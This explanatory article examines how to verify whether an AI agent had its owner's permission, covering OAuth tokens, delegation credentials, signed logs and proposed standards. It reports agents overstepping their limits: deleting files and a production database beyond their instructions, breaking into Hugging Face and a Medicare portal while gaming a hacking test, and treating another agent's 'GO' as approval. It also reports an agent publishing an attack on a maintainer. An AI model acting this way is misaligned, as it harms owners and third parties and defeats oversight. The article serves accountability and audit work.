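# Did the AI Agent Have Permission? Self-Reported Authorization and Verifiable Delegation Records

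## What does it mean for an agent to act within its owner's permission?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out on someone's behalf, such as sending mail, paying for a flight or deleting files. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to decide and act "with limited human supervision". Because supervision is limited, if an agent deletes a woman's file, someone may later have to find out whether she allowed it, a question that would not arise if she had deleted it herself. The deletion going through does not show that she gave permission.

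*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the American Law Institute's legal definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. The paper argues that an agent that exceeds its assigned scope has breached this relationship even if no harm follows. The scope is harder to define for software agents because owners mostly assign tasks in ordinary language, while the systems that let agents act use fixed permissions.

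### The parties

The owner is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts, and whose permission is in question. Technical papers mostly call the owner the "principal" or "user". The operator runs the agent's software. The owner may also be the operator, running the agent on her own laptop, or the operator may be a company that runs agents for many customers. The service is whatever the agent acts on, such as a cloud drive, a bank, or a mail provider. The agent can also affect people who had no part in the arrangement, such as the recipient of a message or a customer whose booking disappears.

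The agent itself has two parts. The model produces text. The harness, the software around the model, supplies it with the task, calls tools and usually writes the log. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, describe how an agent works as a loop. The program gives the model the request, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The model's output selects a tool. The program calls that tool, adds the result to the context and goes round again, until the model's output or the program's own logic ends the task. The draft bars the model from holding any credentials, so that a malicious web page cannot trick it into giving them away. (An IETF working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and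 replaced it with a version of its own.)

So the service receives a request from a program and never deals with the model. The request comes with data meant to show that the program is allowed to make it.

### The old invoices

Suppose an owner tells her agent, "Clear out my old invoices." The agent has an access token, the data it presents to a service to show that it has permission, and this token allows deletion anywhere on her cloud drive. The agent finds a folder of old invoices and tax records and deletes everything in it. The owner says she never allowed it to delete the tax records, but the operator says the token gave it permission.

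She probably meant that the agent should remove invoices she no longer needed and leave alone anything the tax office might want to see, though she may not have thought about the tax records at all. She said only five words, which gave no date for "old" and didn't specify whether "clear out" meant delete or archive. The system encoded permission to delete every file she had. The agent deleted particular files at a particular time. The owner and operator disagree largely about which of these counts as the permission.

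The token in the example is ordinary. Google's *Class DriveService.Scope*, a reference page for programmers, lists a permission to "See, edit, create, and delete all of your Google Drive files", and a narrower one for only the specific files that the owner uses with the app. In *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, Google tells developers not to ask for broad access if their features only touch specific files. With the narrower permission, the agent couldn't have accessed the tax records unless the owner had opened them with the app too. But neither permission can specify invoices, let alone old ones.

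A person or a system has to turn the owner's words into a permission that a machine can check, and this step gets little attention. Kasselman and colleagues call the task in natural language the agent's "mission" and expect a planning step to translate it into access requests, but they leave that translation outside the scope of their draft. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu point out that a credential may record a class of permitted actions but omit the purposes and conditions that came with the original permission. The system can then stay within its technical authorization and still depart from what the owner intended.

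Even when a system correctly translates the owner's permission into a policy, later steps can drop its limits. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system's policy records both the document and the recipient, but the credential it then issues carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service can therefore check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of change "authority drift", where the permission that takes effect at the tool is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the one the owner gave.

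Sometimes an instruction is clear, but the agent does something the instruction doesn't allow. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. A test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to other places on the disk. While cleaning up, the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent destroyed a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus, which no reading of "renumber the pages" allows.

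### Being able to and being allowed to

An agent's tools, tokens and service settings determine what it is able to do, but its permission depends on its owner. Bucci and Lu add that no automated system creates its own authority; it can only use authority that someone entitled to act has passed on. Rules and professional habits keep people from treating access as permission. A bookkeeper with a key to the filing room, for example, does not take the key as permission to shred the files. Software needs explicit checks to enforce the same distinction, and where those are missing, an agent is limited in practice only by what the system lets it do.

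An incident in April 2026 was similar to the invoice example. A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production data, the live data its customers relied on. According to the hosting company, Railway, the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The request was authentic, and Railway's system carried it out. The token gave access to everything in the account. PocketOS says it had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete production data (heise online, *AI agent deletes data*). Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the level of access obvious. Railway later recovered the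 data. The owner and the service agree here that the token allowed more than the task required, but there will probably be no such agreement in most disputes of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their permission when nothing prevents it. They collected 44 documented cases of overstepping and built 286 tasks from them. Each task has an "authorization contract" that contains the owner's instruction, the criteria for finishing the task, and a list of actions outside the permission. The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible in the test environment, but every task can also be finished legitimately. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. This rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of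 model, effort and harness.

An agent can complete its task and still exceed its owner's permission. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) included a forbidden action. An agent can also exceed its permission without doing any damage. The paper opens with Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her the list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. She loses nothing she wanted, but she had asked only for suggestions. Tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overstepping, so an investigator who looks only for damage would miss more than a third of it.

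The 19.2% applies to these tasks, not to agents in general use. It also leaves out any overstepping that the researchers had not listed in advance. They had written down the boundary before the agent started, which gave them an advantage over anyone who investigates a real case.

### Five questions that someone can check

"Did the agent have permission?" is too coarse to check against records. It helps to break it up. Call a recorded permission for a named agent to do stated things for a stated time a *grant*, and the actions and resources it covers its *scope*. Then the questions are:

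1. Did a grant exist?
2. Did the owner make it?
3. Did it cover this action?
4. Was it in force at the time?
5. Did this agent take the action?

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar three-part test. A third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for specific actions. This test suits a service that has to accept or refuse a request now. Someone reviewing a disputed action later also has to establish when the permission applied and which agent acted.

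Answering the fourth question takes more than reading an expiry date. An owner can withdraw a grant early, and Bucci and Lu note that she may do so while an action is under way, so the rules have to settle beforehand whether that action may finish. A grant can also be used up. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each purchasing agent keeps to its limit, but together they buy one more item than the owner permitted.

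The fifth question is hard to answer when a token works for anyone who holds it. Kasselman and colleagues advise against giving agents long-lived keys of this kind, partly because the keys do not show who is using them. Railway's system treated the PocketOS request as it would have treated a request from a deployment script.

| Question | The old invoices | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Did a grant exist? | Yes, behind the token | A token existed, for a different job |
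| Did the owner make it? | Probably; the service's record of her consent would help | The company created the token, but not for this agent's task |
| Did it cover this action? | By the token, yes; by her words, no | By the token, yes; by the company's purpose, no |
| Was it in force? | Yes, unless she had withdrawn it | The token still worked |
| Did this agent take the action? | The drive's log could show a deletion under the token | Owner and service both say so; the token alone could not show it |

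In both cases, most of the dispute is about the third row, and the answer depends on which text one reads as the grant. An action can also pass all five tests and still go against the owner's wishes. Two of the hardest technical questions are how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorization. Booth and colleagues put both to industry as open questions in February 2026. NIST has since published a summary of the replies and still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI").

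### Declarations, credentials, approvals and logs

A declaration is a participant's own statement about what the owner permitted or what the agent did, with nothing attached that others can check. A participant can answer all five questions this way, and the declaration may be the only evidence of what the owner had in mind, but others cannot use it to verify any of the answers.

Credentials include access tokens and delegation credentials. A delegation credential is a signed statement that a named owner has given a named agent a stated scope. A good credential addresses the first three questions, and its expiry date helps with the fourth. How much it proves depends on how the issuer makes it and how the service checks it.

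An approval is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive action or to a wider grant. It is relevant to whether the owner gave permission and whether that permission covered the action. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's own window as authorization by itself. They require a link to a grant from an authorization server, the system that authenticates the owner, records her consent and issues grants.

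A log is a running record of events. It mainly addresses the fifth question, and its timestamps help with the fourth. Bucci and Lu want logs to also record the authority behind each action, since otherwise a reader may see that a deletion happened but not whether anyone had permitted it. Kasselman and colleagues require an audit record to include at least the agent's identifier, the user or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the time.

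### Hashes and signatures

Checking such records relies mainly on two mathematical tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of some data. A program puts the data, whether a sentence or a whole drive, through a fixed calculation that produces a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters in the usual notation for the common SHA-256 method. The same data always produces the same string, while changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different documents with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who noted the hash of a grant on Monday can tell on Friday whether the document she has is still the same.

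To sign a document digitally, a person needs a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which she gives out. Her software calculates the signature from the private key and the document, usually using the document's hash. Anyone with the public key can then test the signature against the document, and the test succeeds only if someone used the private key to sign exactly that text. If the owner signs "Agent 7 may delete files in the folder Invoices until 31 December" and somebody later changes "the folder Invoices" to "the whole drive", the test fails.

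The test does not show who used the key. A thief who has the private key can produce valid signatures, and so can a program that signs while the owner is asleep. The test also does not correct a grant that is too broad. If the owner signed a grant for "the whole drive", the signature is valid and the tax records are within scope.

Hashes also protect logs. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to recorded entries can be detected. Commonly, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. This check can't detect events that were never recorded, so the log will still pass if the harness left out the deletion of the tax records.

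## What can the owner's or the agent's own account establish?

The owner of the deleted tax records says she never allowed the agent to touch them. She is the best witness to what she meant by "Clear out my old invoices", and no token or log can replace her on that point. She is a weak witness on most others. She wasn't watching when the agent ran, so she can't say which files it opened, and she may have forgotten the consent screen that gave it access to the whole drive. She also stands to gain from a narrow reading of her instruction, because the operator may then owe her something. She need not be lying, since someone who has just lost her tax records may honestly believe she always meant to exclude them, even if she never thought about them. An investigator can check her account against her earlier messages. It would be less credible if, for example, she had told the same agent in March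 to delete a similar folder, "tax stuff included".

If the operator is a company, its staff can look up the agent's settings, the instructions that came through its interface and the log of tool calls. Their account will reflect these records only if someone checks them before answering. Staff know the owner's wishes only from what she typed, and they benefit from reading her permission broadly, because that leaves the loss with her. Their account of which files the agent deleted can be checked against the drive's log. When the owner and operator are the same person, outsiders are in a worse position, because the person who gave the instructions also holds the only full copy of them.

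An agent's statement that "the owner approved this" is a different kind of evidence, because the model writes it from whatever text the harness has supplied. If the harness has dropped the start of a long conversation, a real approval may be missing from that text. If the text includes something that looks like an approval, the model may treat it as one, whoever wrote it. An agent has no money to lose, but training that rewards finished tasks can make it more likely to report success. The owner can contradict the agent's statement, and so can an authorization server's records if they contain no matching grant.

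### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. A 1,100-word attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, Shambaugh tried to find out how this had happened. At first nobody knew who owned the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, software that people can use to run agents on their own computers.

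GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, keeps a public, timed record of activity there. From that record, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours in. People don't keep up that pace, so the timing is good evidence that software was doing the posting. It is much weaker evidence about whether a person had asked for the attack, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any time in those 59 hours without leaving a mark on GitHub. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a short post on Schneier's security blog, relayed the story, and a reader commented that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

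The agent gave its own account before anyone came forward as its operator. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that after the matplotlib affair "MJ" had told it to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting effort on arguments. But it identified the MJ who had deployed it as "crabby-rathbun", which was its own account name. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. That seems right, although the operator later gave a similar account of when the guidance came.

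The operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. They said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work and manage its own routine. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. By their account, most of their messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the criticism started, they told the agent to act more professionally. In one line among the denials, the operator literally admits to telling the agent what to say. They probably left out a "not", but an investigator with only this statement would have to guess.

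An outsider can confirm some of this. The operator posted the statement on Rathbun's blog, so they had control of the blog. Shambaugh had earlier suggested a stronger test, in which a claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Passing would tie the person to the agent, but it would not show what that person had typed on the day of the attack.

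The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it was right. The agent's blog had carried the same text without its last several lines, but that copy isn't independent corroboration because the operator could post to the blog too. Shambaugh accepts that the document may be invented. Even if it is genuine, it doesn't show who wrote which line. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. A dated history of the file, which Shambaugh asked for before the operator came forward, could have shown this.

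Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a human wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it. He favored the first explanation partly because the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and many of the usual marks of AI prose. Against it, the operator was anonymous, made only a half-hearted apology and may have wanted attention. They also left the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why. The odds are one man's judgment, but the fact that he mostly believed the denial carries some weight because he was the target and had every reason to blame a human.

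Even if the operator told the truth throughout, it is not obvious that the agent lacked permission. The operator had told it to blog, to answer people as it liked and not to ask first. The "Only Real Rule" in the agent's file was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The attack arguably broke the first part of that rule. But the operator denies only having ordered this particular post, and admits to giving the agent very broad instructions.

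Those admissions are the most believable part of the statement because they make the operator look careless. The denial doesn't hurt the operator's reputation, and outsiders can't check it without the agent's private messages. The admissions still warrant some caution, since a person may admit carelessness to avoid being accused of malice.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Rathbun case had a public trail and an operator whom nobody could question. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had far better records but did not know who the operator was. The company reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. From a log of more than 17,000 events, it could reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the agents had touched, but it did not know which model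 was behind the agents. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked out of its restrictions or an open model that had none, but neither guess was right.

A longer technical timeline followed in late July, titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* according to Willison (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from it describing about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from logs on a code sandbox, an isolated computer that the agent had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. An affected party can evidently know what an agent did almost command by command and still not know on whose behalf it acted.

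OpenAI also didn't know at first that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to its later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but there was no sign yet of a connection to the break-in. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

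The attribution rests on both companies' records as well as OpenAI's confession. Neither company controlled the other's records, and the two sets matched on details that neither could easily have made up. OpenAI's statement alone would have been believable, since few companies would invent such a thing about themselves, but the matching credentials make the attribution much harder to doubt.

Hugging Face still had to wait for OpenAI to explain what the agents were doing in its systems. OpenAI said it had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions removed, and that the models had gone looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face could tell from its logs which data the agents took, but the task they were working on was in OpenAI's records. Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) fit the explanation. OpenAI's models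 had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI was both owner and operator, and it had told the agents to attack something, so whether they had permission depends on the target. OpenAI later said the agents acted outside their task, but one would expect a company in its position to say that. One agent's reasoning from the time is better evidence, because the agent produced it before anyone had an incident to explain: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." However, OpenAI chose which lines to publish, so it matters that two outside research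 groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published a separate report on the same day, 26 August.

Both companies also revised their accounts. On 21 July OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted and what part third parties played. Early statements in a live investigation often contain honest mistakes, so anyone who relies on one should note its date.

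### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, drawing on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, a difference that may only reflect time zones.) On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and had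 confirmed the security flaw by 15 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He complained about the delay and said the investigation would also look at why the government's systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). So for 84 days, only people at the company whose agent had caused the breach were in a position to report it.

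| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Affected party detects it | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI finds it | Alert on 19 July, link made on 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
| First public statement | Hugging Face, 16 July | Australian government, 24 September |
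| OpenAI named in public | 21 July | 24 September |

Services Australia's confirmation on 15 September showed that OpenAI's account was possible, but not what the agent had taken. OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read some internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. Actions like these may leave traces that the agency can find without OpenAI's help.

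The reassuring parts of the email are harder to test. OpenAI said its review had "found no evidence" that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete OpenAI's records were and how carefully its staff searched them. The email offered supporting evidence and a briefing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was helping with a forensic investigation.

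The government could check other parts for itself. OpenAI had reported activity on several Australian government sites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the visits to three sites besides the Medicare portal appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". Albanese pointed out that the portal had blocked the agent and the agent had found a way round. The blocks are evidence of what the government allowed, but establishing what OpenAI had allowed its agent to do would require the agent's instructions and settings, which OpenAI has.

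### Admissions, denials and silence

These statements have some value as evidence even though nobody outside could fully check them. The Australian government learned of the breach because OpenAI told it. The message was late and went to the wrong place, but it exposed the company to a public row and a forensic investigation, and OpenAI had little reason to send it if it wasn't true. Lawyers call this kind of statement an admission against interest. People rarely make false ones, and when they do, it is usually to protect someone else or to hide something worse.

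The same reasoning helps in reading a long account such as OpenAI's reports of August 2026. OpenAI discloses that in late May, weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. These admissions embarrass the company and deserve a good deal of trust. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but unlike the admissions, it needs outside testing, because the company is estimating how well its own product would have done.

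An owner's silence is poor evidence that nothing happened. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The edit history established what the agents had posted, but it took people inside the company to show what OpenAI knew and when.

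### When an agent reports that it had approval

In the Hugging Face records, one agent treated a message from another agent as authorization, although nobody entitled to give authorization had done so. According to OpenAI, the first agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, noting in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" in its reasoning.

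The apparent approval was a message from another agent in the same position, with no more right to permit an attack on Hugging Face than this agent had. If an investigator had asked this agent whether it had approval, it might well have said yes and pointed to the message. Its account could establish that it had received the message and acted on it, but not that any person had given permission. Checking that requires tracing the message to its sender and finding out what the sender was entitled to allow.

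The agent's reasoning is still useful evidence. It contains both the doubt and the supposed approval, in the order they appeared, and a short final report to an owner could easily omit the doubt. Other agents in the same incident read the board and declined to take part, so the setting alone doesn't explain what this one did. But the reasoning is also model output, so it needs to be checked against what the agent did. OpenAI found that many of these agents were reasoning about how to satisfy the test's grading program and misunderstood how it worked.

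Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose the invoice agent had found no folder called "Invoices" and had instead cleared out a folder that held both invoices and tax records. If it then reported that it had cleared out the old invoices, the report would be true, but it would leave out the tax records, and the owner would have no reason to ask about them until she needed them.

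## What does a delegation credential prove, and how is it checked?

When the owner finds out that her tax records are gone, the operator can support its claim that the agent had access to them by pointing to the agent's access token. Services usually issue these tokens through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your calendar or files. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes how an application can get limited access to a service, either with the approval of the person who controls the data or on its own behalf. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor, keeps both routes. Only the first route produces evidence about an owner's permission.

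### How the agent gets a token

When a person delegates to an agent, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a version of OAuth called the authorization code grant. With the invoice agent it would go like this:

1. The agent sends the owner's browser to the drive's authorization server, along with its own name and the access it wants.
2. The owner signs in, preferably with a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone or laptop that a fake login page can't capture.
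3. The server shows her the access that the agent wants, and she approves it.
4. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
5. The agent contacts the server directly, authenticates with its own credential and hands over the code.
6. The server checks the code and returns an access token.
7. The agent attaches the token to its requests to the drive.

The agent never sees the owner's password. The code passes through the owner's browser, where other software might copy it, but a thief would also need the agent's credential to exchange the code for a token.

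The owner gives permission at step 3, and the authorization server holds the only direct record of it. If the drive company runs that server, as is usual for consumer services, neither the agent nor the operator controls the record. An operator that runs its own authorization server controls the evidence of whether its agent had permission, so a reviewer should treat that evidence with more caution.

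Her instruction, "Clear out my old invoices", plays no part in this. She may have approved the access in March, when she installed the agent, and typed the instruction in December. South and colleagues point out that OAuth had to let access continue while the user is away, so the server can keep issuing tokens without asking her again. The time on a token is therefore when the server issued it, which may be months after she agreed.

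### What the token contains

Many access tokens follow the format that Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, specifies: a short header, a set of labelled fields and the authorization server's signature. The format became a standard in 2021, and every major identity provider now supports it, according to Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026). A token for the invoice agent might look like this, with shortened names and without the signature:

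```
Header
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-12" }

Fields
{
  "iss": "drive-login",
  "sub": "owner-4821",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "drive-api",
  "scope": "files.read files.delete",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "jti": "tok-77f3"
}
```

The header gives the type of token, the signing method and the key that the server used. In the fields, "iss" is the authorization server that issued the token and "jti" is the token's own serial number. The two long numbers count seconds from the start of 1970. Here they mean that the server issued the token at 9:00 on 1 December 2026, Greenwich time, and that it expires an hour later. The remaining fields matter most in a dispute:

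| Field | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The owner's account | Who was using the account |
| `client_id` | The agent | Which model it ran and what text the model received |
| `aud` | The service that should accept the token | Whether the agent ever used it there |
| `scope` | The permitted actions, separated by spaces | Which files, and for what task |
| `exp` | When the token stops working | Whether the owner withdrew permission sooner |

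A reviewer should check the "sub" field first. If the agent obtained the token on its own behalf, it normally holds the agent's name instead of a person's. Such a token can be valid and still not be evidence that any owner permitted anything.

### What the service checks

Before it deletes a file, the drive should check roughly the following:

1. The header marks this as an access token, so that some other signed document, such as proof of a login, can't stand in for one.
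2. The issuer is an authorization server that the drive trusts.
3. The signature matches that server's public key.
4. The audience is this drive. A token for the owner's mail service fails here.
5. The token has not expired.
6. The scope covers the requested action.
7. The drive's own rules allow it. For instance, the owner must have the right to delete the file herself.

The request to delete the tax records passes all seven, since the files are hers and the scope includes deletion.

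Once the drive has the server's public key, it can check the signature and the fields without contacting anyone. Authlib's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, the manual for a programming library, lists this as an advantage because it saves a network request each time. Other authorization servers issue tokens that the service can't interpret, so it has to ask the server what the token permits and whether it is still active. This is called introspection. Kasselman and colleagues accept either method. Introspection can also help a later investigation, because if the authorization server logs these queries, it has its own record that somebody presented the token, and when.

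For privacy, Kasselman and colleagues want services to log an identifier or a hash instead of the whole token. Months later, a reviewer may find only "tok-77f3" beside a deletion in the drive's log, and will need the authorization server's records to learn what that token allowed. Both sets of records therefore have to be kept long enough for such a review.

### Separate credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation

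An ordinary token gives the drive no information about the agent except a name, and the authorization server signs it rather than the owner. South and colleagues propose using three credentials to change both.

A user ID token identifies the owner. Websites already rely on this token when people sign in through Google or Microsoft, and the company that handled the login signs it. An agent ID token identifies the agent and can include documentation of what the agent can do and where it is weak. The owner then signs a delegation token, which contains references to the first two, such as their hashes. The delegation token also has an expiry time or an address where services can check whether it has been revoked, and it may include the agent's limits and a summary of its goal. If somebody tries to use the delegation token with a different agent, the hashes no longer match.

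The owner could also give an assistant separate credentials for work and private life. A service could then refuse to let the assistant use her work documents to fill in a personal form.

The agent ID token is only as reliable as its issuer. Its signature shows who issued the description of the agent's abilities, but the agent may perform worse than described. South and colleagues also suggest that a vendor could register an agent in the background when the user creates it. This is convenient, but the user might not know the registration exists, so it would be weak evidence that she chose anything.

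### From the owner's words to access rules

The delegation token can carry precise limits, but people mostly express limits in ordinary language. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as particular folders. Conventional software enforces resource limits reliably, because somebody can list the folders. Tasks are harder to list, and phrases like "private emails" mean different things in different contexts.

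Their solution is to have a language model draft the rules and the user approve them. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write in the directories about "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of the financial folders. The model turns this into a formal policy that lists the permitted directories and explicitly denies access to "financials2023". The user corrects the policy if necessary and approves it. Ordinary software then enforces it, so even if a malicious web page misleads the agent's model, the agent can't get into a forbidden folder.

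For the invoice job, the model might allow deletion in the folders "Invoices 2015" to "Invoices 2018" and forbid it in "Tax". This would have saved the tax records only if they were in a folder whose name identified them as tax records. If they were in "Invoices 2017", the policy would allow their deletion, and the owner would probably approve it because the folder name looks right. South and colleagues leave the testing of such translations to future work, and this seems the weakest part of the proposal.

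It would still improve the evidence, because an approved policy is a single text that the owner has seen and the software applies. If the system keeps dated versions, a reviewer can also see which was in force when the agent acted.

### AIMS and the case against shared keys

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo argues that the industry already has most of the standards it needs for agents and mainly lacks an account of how they fit together. The IETF draft he wrote with Kasselman and others takes the same view. It defines no new protocol. It treats an agent as a "workload", meaning a running piece of software that, like any other, needs an identity, and shows which existing standards could serve at each stage.

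The latest version of the draft under the names of Kasselman and colleagues is version 03, from 6 July 2026. By 9 September, WIMSE, the working group on workload identity, had adopted the draft and renamed it AIMS, short for Agent Identity Management System, the conceptual model it describes. Adoption gives the group control of the text, which it can still change, but does not make the draft a standard.

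In the July version, every agent gets exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. Before issuing a credential for that identifier, the system can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on. The credential ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. It must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The agent uses the credential to authenticate at step 5 of the OAuth flow. The layers above this cover authorization, monitoring and the response to changes in risk.

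The draft's objection to long-lived keys applies most to static API keys, the long strings that many services issue to programmers. Anyone who presents one can access the account. These keys also don't show who is using them, and they are awkward to replace.

Several of the alternatives require the agent to prove that it holds a private key. In one method, the agent signs each request, and the signature covers the type of request, its target and a hash of its contents. A thief who copies the credential but not the private key can't produce new signatures. Kasselman and colleagues also permit some short-lived credentials that work for any holder, so an investigator can't assume a credential has this protection just because the operator says it follows AIMS.

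There is some sign of adoption. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake let programs sign in to their platforms without static keys. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer, and requires that the platform never reassign an agent's identifier. This small rule helps anyone reading old logs, because a reused identifier could make a new agent look responsible for something its predecessor did.

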